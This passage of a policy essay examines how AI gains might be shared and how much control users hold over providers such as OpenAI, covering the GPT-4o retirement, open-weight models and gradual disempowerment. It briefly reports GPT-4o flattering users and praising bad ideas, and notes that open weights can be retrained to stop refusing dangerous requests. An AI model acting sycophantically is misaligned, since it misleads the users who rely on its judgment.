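
In their model, wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. Investment raises pay by giving workers more capital to work with, while automation lowers it by pushing more people into fewer tasks. If there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do, wages can rise forever. If human abilities have a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse, and they may start falling before then if automation outpaces investment. The model doesn't show which outcome is likely, because nobody knows how much human work is too complex for AI.

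The economics writer Noah Smith is more hopeful in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He argues that even if AI could do every job better than people, computing power would be limited, and its owners would use it where it earned most. If replacing a clerk for an hour took computing power that could earn $500 designing drugs, it would be wasteful to use it on clerical work that a person would do for $30. The weakness is that companies can keep building chips. If they build so many that the same computing power costs $1, the clerk would have to work for about $1 an hour to compete.

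OpenAI's shortage of computing power supports Smith's argument for now. But AI of a given ability is getting cheaper so quickly that scarcity probably won't protect ordinary office work for long.

### Would governments still need their citizens?

A sharp fall in wages could also change politics. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AGI to oil. Some oil-rich countries tend to be badly governed, which economists call the "resource curse". A state funded by taxes on workers has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy, but one funded by oil can neglect them. Drago and Laine fear that AGI will give governments and companies everywhere an income that doesn't depend on people.

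Drago and Laine think a monthly payment from the state is not enough, because people who produce nothing that the powerful need may have little means of defending it. They want ordinary people to have AI that makes them more capable and that they control themselves, along with stronger democratic institutions. They therefore partly agree with OpenAI about access, but an account that OpenAI can limit or close gives its user much less independence than they want.

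Research on oil states suggests that the resource curse is avoidable. The economists Mehlum, Moene and Torvik found in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006) that natural resources held back growth in countries with weak institutions but not in those with strong ones. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy with good public services. The economists Acemoglu and Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that societies can also steer technology toward helping workers rather than replacing them.

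These are good reasons not to treat the curse as inevitable, but Norway offers limited reassurance. It had a strong democracy before it found oil, and its companies and government still needed Norwegian workers afterward. No country has kept its institutions for decades after most of its people stopped earning a living. This worry is a good reason to set up public claims on AI income while workers still have bargaining power.

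### What do jobs and wages show so far?

The United States does not have mass unemployment. HRD America reported in December that the unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls had fallen by 6,000.

White-collar work looks weaker. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) covers a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from employers not hiring, and the report names AI as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and the pandemic hiring boom at technology companies could also explain part of it.

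Layoffs that companies blame on AI are a small part of the total. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers ordinarily lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. Company statements are an unreliable measure because executives may blame AI for cuts that had other causes, or automate a job without announcing it when someone leaves. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, so AI is creating some jobs, at least while the construction lasts.

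Payroll records provide some of the clearest evidence on substitution. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, while employment held up where they mostly used it to assist their own work, as the theory of complements and substitutes predicts. AI may therefore be harming people looking for a first job more than people who already have one.

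Workers are also getting a smaller share of national income. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times (December 2026). This puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

AI probably explains only part of that fall. Labor's share had been slowly falling since about 2000, long before ChatGPT. Output per hour grew 2.1% over the year, at the low end of the range for the past two years (Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026), when it should be growing unusually fast if AI were already doing a large part of people's work. OpenAI has no profits that could account for the change, although chipmakers and other suppliers earn a great deal from AI.

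The evidence so far is consistent with AI replacing a modest amount of human work, mostly that of young office workers. It doesn't show that access has failed as a way to share the gains, but it is weak evidence about the effects of AGI, which no one has yet sold to employers.

### Six ways to share the gains

People have proposed several ways to share AI income, or the computing power that produces it. None of them would give people a secure income yet.

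| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | Who governs it | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause, 2020 | AI companies that sign, if their profits become enormous | Humanity broadly | Depends on the agreement | No leading developer appears to have signed |
| Universal basic compute, 2024 | Not specified | Everyone | Not specified | No |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund, 2026 | Left to policymakers and AI companies | Every citizen | Not specified | No |
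| Reported gift of OpenAI shares, 2026 | OpenAI's shareholders, and those of other US developers that join | The American public | Not settled | No |
| Sanders's bill, 2026 | Shareholders of large AI companies | Americans | Seven commissioners | No, unless Congress passes it |
| Anthropic's fund, 2026 | Anthropic's shareholders | Not yet chosen | Anthropic, which owns the fund | Partly, but the board decides on increases |

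#### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits that are extraordinarily large relative to the world's economic output. A company that thinks such profits are unlikely expects to give up little by signing, and it gains goodwill now. It would have far more to lose by agreeing after it had made the money.

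Suppose a company promised to give away 20% of any profit above 1% of world output. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so the promise would apply only to profit above $1.2 trillion, much more than any company has ever earned. If the company made $2 trillion, it would give away $160 billion, or about $19 for each person on Earth. If it made $500 billion by replacing office workers, it would owe nothing.

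The main weakness of promises to share AI profits is that a company can renegotiate them before they pay out, as OpenAI did with its profit cap. A windfall clause would need outside beneficiaries with the right and the means to enforce it.

#### Universal basic compute

On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, Altman wondered whether the future might look more like universal basic compute than universal basic income. Everyone would get a slice of a future model's computing capacity, which they could use, sell, or donate to a cause such as cancer research. The right to sell makes this much more valuable than a ChatGPT account. The translator could rent her slice to a drug company and live on the proceeds, without having to find a way to earn money using AI.

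The value of a slice would depend on how it was defined. If it were a fixed quantity of AI work that costs $100 a month today, and prices fell 13-fold a year, it would sell for under $8 after one year and about 59 cents after two. A fixed percentage of the world's computing power would keep its value much better, because the holder would have a claim, close to ownership, on new chips as companies built them.

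It would also be expensive. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) cites a projection that AI-related investment will exceed $1 trillion worldwide this year. Dividing all of it equally would give each person about $120 worth and leave nothing for existing customers. Altman hasn't said who would provide the capacity or decide the size of a slice.

#### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

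OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. The fund would invest for the long term in both AI companies and businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The broad portfolio is sensible because, if competition keeps AI cheap, much of the gain will go to companies that use it, and a fund that owned only AI developers would miss that gain.

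The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* notes that OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out where the fund's money would come from. In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) calls the mechanism vague and objects that the fund would tie social programs to the AI industry's success.

Altman once proposed a much more specific plan, which Gardels quotes, to tax companies above a certain size at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If a company paid by issuing new shares and the fund kept them all, the fund would own about 22% of the company after ten years and half after about 27. The tax would eventually have taken as much as the bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in 2026, but slowly enough for investors to plan for it.

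#### A gift of shares to the government

In the summer of 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake*, Altman raised the idea with President Trump, two cabinet members and Sanders, and suggested that every leading American developer give the same percentage. The model for the plan was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1 to 5% and says the shares would be donated at no cost to taxpayers.

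The talks were very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. One possibility was to put shares into "Trump accounts", a federal savings program for children. Some investors told Axios the idea looked like a public relations stunt.

Existing shareholders, including the OpenAI Foundation, would bear the cost of the gift. If OpenAI issued new shares equal to 5% of the company, every owner's stake would shrink by 5%. The Foundation held about 22%, so it would lose more than $9 billion at the March valuation. Some of the money for Americans would therefore come from a charity whose mission is to benefit all of humanity.

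#### Sanders's 50% plan

Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, sets the threshold at $200 million in yearly sales from AI, including data centers, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business within 90 days.

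Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5% a year would provide $350 billion annually, or a little over $1,000 per American, though the bill would also let the money go to health care, education and housing.

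That estimate depends on share prices holding up after the tax. Many AI companies also pay small dividends or none, so the fund might have to sell shares every year to raise the cash. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. That is true only in that taxpayers wouldn't have paid for the shares, because the public's payments would still fall if the fund lost value.

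Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) calls the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. According to IANS, the Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, has warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer as unconstitutional.

#### Anthropic's fund

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to stockholder approval. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), its board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might give to nonprofits or directly pay particular groups, such as workers displaced by AI.

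The rising stake resembles OpenAI's old cap, since the public's share is largest if the company becomes enormously valuable. But Anthropic's wording leaves the size of the stake uncertain. Suppose the company's value grows to ten times the baseline. If each step is a rise of half the baseline value, there are 18 steps, and the fund's stake could reach 41%. If each step is a 50% rise from the previous step, there are five, and the stake could reach 15%. In either case the board could decline to add anything.

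Anthropic chose a wholly owned limited liability company for its fund instead of a charity. This structure allows direct payments to individuals, but it has fewer disclosure requirements and no minimum annual spending. In *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026), Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, describes the announcement as more of an intention than an act. Days after the announcement, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund, who would receive money or when, according to *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (EconoTimes, 2026).

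Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the founders hold a majority of the general shareholder vote, which elects three of the seven directors, and that a trust elects the other four. The trustees appoint their own successors, so displaced workers have no formal way to influence the board that could increase the fund's stake.

### How much is 5% of OpenAI?

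At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake is worth $42.6 billion. Splitting that among about 342 million Americans would give each person a one-time payment of roughly $125. If a fund instead kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value a year, each person would get about $5 a year, less than the price of one month of ChatGPT Go.

Alaska's fund can pay far more because it holds far more per person. It has over $89 billion for fewer than 750,000 residents, or about $120,000 each, and it paid each of them $1,000 in 2025. A fund with 5% of OpenAI would have about one-thousandth as much per person.

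Including more companies would increase the payout. Sanders estimates that half of the industry is worth $7 trillion, so the whole would be worth about $14 trillion. A 5% stake in all of it would be worth $700 billion, or about $2,050 per American. At a 4% annual return, each person would receive $82 a year, compared with the $4,000 a month that the translator in the earlier example lost.

*OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post about the offer, also argues that dividends from 5% of the industry can't replace wages on a large scale. It adds that they would make people who lost their jobs depend on the success of the companies that displaced them. The first objection is right, but the second is weaker than it sounds, because a fund that gains value when AI replaces workers pays most when workers most need the money, much as insurance does. This works only if the stake is large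 and AI companies keep a good part of the gains as profit.

### Would a government shareholder go easy on OpenAI?

A government that owns part of OpenAI would lose money if it delayed one of the company's products. By the time the offer became public, the White House was already involved in deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% stake would lose more than $4 billion.

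Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Washington can't stay neutral toward companies it partly owns, because it also buys from, taxes, investigates and can prosecute them (reported in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking protection from regulation, among other things.

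But governments do regulate products that bring them money. The blog post on the 5% offer points out that Britain promoted electric cars while collecting large taxes on fuel, and that governments both tax cigarettes and strictly control them. The US government also already has a bigger interest in AI profits than a 5% stake would give it, through the 21% federal corporate tax. It would collect 21 cents of each dollar of OpenAI's taxable profit, and the stake would add a claim on about 4 cents more.

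The comparison with taxes weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it. A tax applies to every profitable company, while owning shares in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to favor it over its rivals. Share prices also react to a regulator's decision the same day, long before tax revenue changes. A fund could reduce these problems by holding shares in many companies and keeping its managers separate from the regulators.

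Sanders wants the fund's votes to have the opposite effect, letting the public block harmful decisions and slow AI down. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), who also support public stakes, argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the "civic dividends". Whether public ownership makes oversight weaker or stricter probably depends on who casts the votes, so the effect could change from one administration to the next.

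### Most of humanity is outside the United States

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so a fund that paid only them would leave out about 96% of the people OpenAI pledged to benefit. Dividing the $42.6 billion among everyone on Earth would give each person a one-time payment of about $5.

People in poorer countries may need the money more. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that AI could undo gains developing countries have made from world trade, because it saves on labor, which many of them have in abundance. If an American company replaces a call center in Manila with AI, the workers there lose their wages, while any profit is taxable mainly where the company reports it. Those workers can easily get a free ChatGPT account, but they would receive American tax revenue or fund dividends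 only if American politicians, who answer to American voters, decided to share them.

The best practical argument for access as a form of global sharing is that OpenAI can offer the same model in Lagos and Chicago without a treaty, and its free plan already reaches far more people abroad than any proposed dividend would. Access is therefore easier to share across borders than income, but it would no more replace a Filipino call-center worker's lost wages than it would the translator's.

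Of the six proposals, only the Windfall Clause and universal basic compute are clearly meant for the whole world. The OpenAI Foundation can also spend abroad, and Anthropic's fund may. In its April paper, OpenAI focused on the United States but acknowledged that the solutions "must ultimately be global".

### What OpenAI's proposals imply about access

OpenAI's own policy proposals are hard to reconcile with the idea that access is enough. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists a "Right to AI" and a Public Wealth Fund separately. If wide use of AI reliably gave people a share of the income, they would have little need for the fund.

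The Decoder reports that in the April paper, OpenAI also warned that the gains could concentrate in a few "firms like OpenAI" even as the technology becomes more "widely used". In that case, many people would have access to AI while the money from it still went to a few owners.

OpenAI also suggested several ways to prepare for the translator's situation. It suggested taxes on automated labor, and higher taxes on capital gains for the richest people, to keep Social Security and health programs funded if wages shrink. It proposed cash and training support that would start automatically when job losses passed set thresholds. For people still in work, it suggested trials of a 32-hour week at full pay. The shorter week would give workers part of AI's productivity gains as free time, which a ChatGPT subscription can't do if their employer expects more output.

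OpenAI gave itself few duties in these plans. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that the company asked for comments on them and had received more than 400 responses by June. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, thinks the paper should be taken seriously, but she doesn't want the company with the most at stake to have the last word. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment calls it "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Goldman's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports both views.

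Leicht is right that such large changes won't happen without political work, and he suggests that the industry spend its lobbying money on them. OpenAI could also act without waiting for Congress, by signing a windfall clause or putting shares into an independent fund for people both inside and outside the United States. It can fairly answer that the Foundation already owns a much larger stake than the 5% Anthropic started with. But OpenAI proposed a public fund months after that stake was in place, which suggests that it doesn't think the Foundation and free accounts are enough for the future it expects.

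## Do users have any control over the AI they use?

In the second half of its pledge, OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Altman's answer in *Our principles* is to equip everyone with AI, but as The Decoder observed, OpenAI can do that and still be the central provider. A billion people may each be able to do more than before while they all depend on one company's decisions. OpenAI can do any of the following without asking its users:

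- change how a model behaves, for everyone at once
- rewrite the terms of use
- suspend or close an account
- raise prices or tighten limits
- retire a model

Most online services have similar powers, within limits set by contracts and consumer law. These powers matter more as people come to rely on a service. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes loses little when the model changes, but a bookkeeper who has spent a year fitting her work around one model may lose weeks.

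### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It also replaced the menu for choosing a model with software that selected one automatically, which broke some users' carefully built routines, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who had relied on GPT-4o through anxiety and depression and called its removal a "bait-and-switch" in a post with 10,000 upvotes.

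Altman relented within a day, saying that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that OpenAI would "watch usage" while deciding for how long (Geek News Central, *With GPT-5’s Launch, OpenAI Has Removed Older Models*, 2025). He announced the model's return the following Tuesday (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints*, 2025). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called the removal "a miss" in an interview with Heath (*ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, 2025). Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew the model again.

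On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models had a better personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. GPT-5.1, one of the two models it named as having these improvements, was also gone from ChatGPT by March 11, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

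The 0.1% figure probably understates how much people wanted GPT-4o. OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers (The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026)). They were about one in 18 of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time. If the figure is a share of all users, nearly 2% of subscribers were choosing GPT-4o on a given day. That is still a small minority, and OpenAI has to pay for the chips and staff that keep an old model running.

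There was also a case for retiring GPT-4o against the wishes of the users who liked it. It had a reputation for flattering people, and someone who depends on a flattering chatbot may be a poor judge of whether to keep it. But OpenAI did not give this as its reason, and it had continued selling access to the model for six more months to the people most attached to it.

People's control over the change depended on what kind of customer they were. Free users lost GPT-4o in August 2025 and never got it back, while subscribers got it back for six months. Large customers can turn on some older models for a limited time while they adapt, as OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains. Developers could still buy access to GPT-4o through the API after it left ChatGPT, so subscribers who could program, or who found an app built on the API, could keep talking to it.

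The protest worked because it was loud and some of the protesters were paying users. It won a delay, but OpenAI set the condition for ending the delay, measured whether it had been met, and chose the date.

### Can the public change ChatGPT's rules?

OpenAI has tried more formal ways of hearing from the public. The first was ten $100,000 grants, which its nonprofit announced in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023). Each team had to build a trial process for deciding how AI systems should behave, and run it with at least 500 people. The suggested questions included whether an assistant should give medical advice and how it should describe public figures.

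OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports what ten winning teams learned, out of nearly 1,000 that applied from 113 countries. Among the encouraging results, one team's process produced guidelines on divisive subjects, including vaccines, that each won over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Two teams found that people who took part became more confident that the public could help guide AI.

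The teams also faced problems that any such process would have. Opinions often changed from one day to the next. People recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others. Speech-recognition software worked poorly for Tagalog and other Philippine languages, which made it harder to include people who spoke them.

OpenAI wrote at the outset that the experiments were not intended to be binding, "at least for now", but it did promise to set up a team that would build public input into its models.

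#### The 2025 survey

That team's main result so far concerns the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries for *Collective alignment* (2025). Each person read between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. A separate AI model then ranked the same answers by following the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

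The 80% figure is weaker support for OpenAI's rules than it seems. The company chose the requests and generated the answers, so participants could only express preferences among the options it gave them. OpenAI also acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the model that applied the rules, which could make the rules look closer to public opinion than they are.

OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers decided which to accept. They were less likely to accept changes to the rules with the highest authority. The survey was therefore advisory, though it had some effect. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that ChatGPT may write political content for a broad audience. OpenAI refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, which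 many participants wanted, and put off a decision on erotica for adults.

The refusal on political content was defensible. A single letter written to persuade a worried pensioner does little harm, but a campaign could order a million of them, each playing on a different person's fears. Participants who judged one answer at a time had no reason to think about harm on that scale. OpenAI admits that it didn't ask them to weigh such trade-offs or show them its final proposals. A smaller group that heard from experts and argued over several days could have weighed both the trade-offs and the proposals, and OpenAI had already paid for experiments with that kind of deliberation.

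In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and ultimately decides. The survey falls short on both deliberation and decision. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) warns that such schemes can be democratic in name only, and cites two philosophers, Schuster and Kilov, who think all current proposals are.

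#### A dataset of public criteria

In January 2026, OpenAI's researchers published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a newer scheme that used responses from the same group of participants and collected the reasons behind their preferences as well as the preferences. Participants scored criteria for a good answer from -10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, for instance, they wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. The finished dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests.

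The researchers then tested whether the criteria could predict how people would rank new answers. When one answer scored higher than another, people preferred it a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The criteria predicted the group's overall ranking better, at about 75%. They therefore contain information about what people want, but would be a rough guide to any one person's wishes.

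Developers can use this dataset to check a model against public preferences, including preferences OpenAI rejected. But it gives the public even less formal influence than the survey did, because it need not lead to any rule change. The researchers describe the criteria as the participants' views and "not OpenAI" policy.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on AI and decentralized technology, concludes that AI companies have explored democratic control of model behavior but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted it. That is a little harsh on OpenAI, which did change some wording. The survey also describes an experiment involving Anthropic in which members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. A model trained on those principles showed less social bias than one trained on the standard set. Developers can evidently train a working model on rules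 written by the public, so the harder problem is getting a company to accept rules it dislikes.

From 2009, Facebook let users vote on some changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 669,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed Facebook's plan to abolish the votes. The threshold was around 300 million, so turnout fell far short and Facebook abolished the votes anyway. A randomly chosen panel, like a jury, would avoid the problem of low turnout because it needs a few hundred committed people rather than hundreds of millions of voters.

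### What can users change for themselves?

People have more control over their own conversations. They can choose ChatGPT's tone, write standing instructions, and decide whether it remembers earlier chats. If someone asks for blunt answers, the model is supposed to give them without anyone at OpenAI approving the request.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the limits of this freedom. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Hard rules, mostly against serious harm and lawbreaking, apply whatever a user or developer says. Defaults apply until someone changes them. A user can change the tone by writing in a different style, but has to ask explicitly for an answer that departs from objectivity. When a company builds an app on OpenAI's models, its instructions generally take priority over those of the app's users.

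Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to these rules, and a group of staff from different departments approves it. Outsiders can read the rules, criticize them and send feedback, but they have no power to repeal them. OpenAI reports that many changes have come from such feedback. It says it wants the arrival of AGI to be "democratically legible". Reading the rules lets users tell whether an odd refusal is a fault or a policy.

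The settings also can't protect users from decisions OpenAI makes about the whole service. After the company removed GPT-4o, a subscriber could ask a newer model to sound warmer but couldn't keep using the old one.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) similarly distinguishes aligning AI with people's values from giving people collective control over it. Control depends on who takes part, at which stage, in which decisions, and how their input affects the outcome. A chatbot's owner could guess users' wishes well enough to match them perfectly, but the users would still have no control if the owner changed its mind.

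### Control without permission

On August 5, 2025, two days before it removed GPT-4o, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Open-weight means that anyone can download the models' trained parameters and run them without OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI can never remove them. The smaller model runs on a good home computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, while the larger needs a data-center chip with 80 gigabytes. The license lets people modify the models and sell what they make without asking OpenAI.

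Downloadable models give users much more control than a survey or a setting does. A clinic could install gpt-oss on a computer in its own building, keep patients' records there, and use the same model for ten years. OpenAI could not raise the price, close the account or change the model's behavior. People without suitable hardware can benefit too, because many competing companies can host the same model.

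But the clinic would control only one copy of one model. It would have no say in whether OpenAI publishes a better one, and by 2026 gpt-oss was far behind the company's best. OpenAI never published GPT-4o's parameters, so the people most attached to that model couldn't keep it. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish strong open-weight models, so people who want to run their own model depend less on OpenAI. They still need a company that can afford to train a model and is willing to publish it.

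People who want to do harm gain the same independence. Someone with the parameters can retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and nobody can cut off their access. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of it to help with biological and cyber attacks, and concluded that even this version was below the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI could not have recalled the model if that conclusion had been wrong.

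Central control lets a company fix flaws much faster. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o so flattering that it praised obviously bad ideas, and OpenAI reversed the update for everyone within days. A flaw in an open-weight model remains in every copy until its owner replaces it.

Open weights are therefore a good way to limit the provider's power when society can tolerate the worst misuse of a model. The case for them weakens as models become more dangerous, and the most dangerous models would also give their owner the most power. For the strongest systems, users will probably have to rely on controls on the provider instead.

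### Can users leave?

Users usually control a provider through competition. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice", and observed that each can make an organization improve. The GPT-4o protest involved both, as people complained in public and canceled their subscriptions.

ChatGPT users can switch to other chatbots. In the survey behind the estimates of consumer surplus, AI users used an average of 2.6 tools. Rival chatbots can do most everyday tasks about as well, and opening an account takes a few minutes.

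A service gets harder to leave the longer someone uses it. ChatGPT may have a record from past chats that a user has diabetes, dislikes long answers and is halfway through a divorce, and the user would have to tell a new chatbot all this again. A company may have connected ChatGPT to its files and trained its staff to use it. Lehane's proposal to let people take their data to a rival would help, but a file of old conversations doesn't make a different model respond in the same way. Many people also use the AI that their employer or school has chosen.

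Paying users can also put more pressure on OpenAI by threatening to leave than free users can. If 500,000 Plus subscribers canceled, OpenAI would lose $10 million a month. If 500,000 free users left, it would save about $420,000 a month at the earlier estimate of 84 cents each, minus what it would have earned from showing them ads or later selling them subscriptions. The people who most need free access therefore have the least power to punish the company for changing it.

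Leaving a chatbot works best against decisions that rivals would not copy. People can replace a rude chatbot with a polite one, but switching doesn't help if every company retires old models, shows ads or builds systems that replace office workers. Only a few companies can afford to train the strongest models, and they face similar pressure from investors.

### Useful tools and less influence

A broader worry is that people could have excellent AI, choose freely between providers, and still lose influence over the society around them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without any AI system seizing power or any sudden leap in AI capabilities.

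Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, cultures and governments serve people even moderately well today. One is that people deliberately control them, such as by voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing what to buy. The other, which Drago and Laine also argue in *The Intelligence Curse*, is that these institutions depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because institutions have always depended on people.

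If AI replaces most human work, people will have less influence as workers and consumers, because strikes will lose their force and people will have less to spend on the things they value. Competition speeds this up, because a company that insists on human decisions may lose to one that lets AI act faster. Companies that profit can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to resist.

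People might not feel poorer while this happened. Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods and consumers buy $70 of them, roughly the American share today. Decades later it produces $1,000 and consumers buy $140. They can afford twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from 70% to 14%, so companies have much less reason to care what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worst case they describe, people can't compete with AI-run businesses for land and energy, and struggle to meet basic needs.

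The same could happen on a small scale at OpenAI. Subscribers had some influence in 2025 because their payments mattered. If companies running millions of AI agents one day provide nearly all of OpenAI's revenue, it could ignore a revolt by chatbot users and lose little money.

How individuals use AI may also matter. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, argues that deferring to AI disempowers people when it distorts their view of reality or leads them to judgments that don't reflect their values, but that deference isn't harmful in itself. If people who defer in this way outcompete those who don't, more of the economy's important work could drift from what humans want.

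#### Would only some people lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of online notes, replies in detail to *Gradual Disempowerment*. Its author thinks the most convincing versions of the disempowerment story are really about either AI that doesn't do what its owners want or power concentrated among a few humans. If AI follows its owners' wishes, the income it earns goes to people who own capital, and governments can tax it. The leaders of a few countries and companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control. Because the process is gradual, people could respond as problems appeared.

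This is a strong objection to the claim that *all* humans would lose power. It is much less reassuring for ordinary ChatGPT users, because the author agrees that most people could lose influence while owners, executives and officials kept theirs. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to about concentrated power, which is the pledge's concern.

The point about timing is also less reassuring for ordinary people than for leaders. Workers who notice the problem late may already have lost their power to strike, whereas a president would still have an army and a budget. However, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress. A long slowdown would give institutions time to adapt.

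The notes suggest that many oversight problems might disappear if everyone had an AI that actively represented their political interests. This is the best argument that Altman and Pachocki's "personal AGI" could protect people's influence as well as help them with daily tasks. Such an assistant could read every bill before a legislature, explain how each would affect its owner, and help her object in time.

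But companies and governments would have such systems too, and would find it easier to coordinate them, because a company's thousand AI agents can all pursue one goal, while a million citizens' assistants would have to reconcile their owners' different goals. The assistant would also need to be loyal to its owner in a dispute with the company that made it. A user who asked ChatGPT to help her campaign for a tax on OpenAI would have to trust OpenAI not to interfere. OpenAI commits in its Model Spec never to use its hidden instructions to deliberately compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. This promise is valuable, but OpenAI can amend it.

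### Who can overrule OpenAI?

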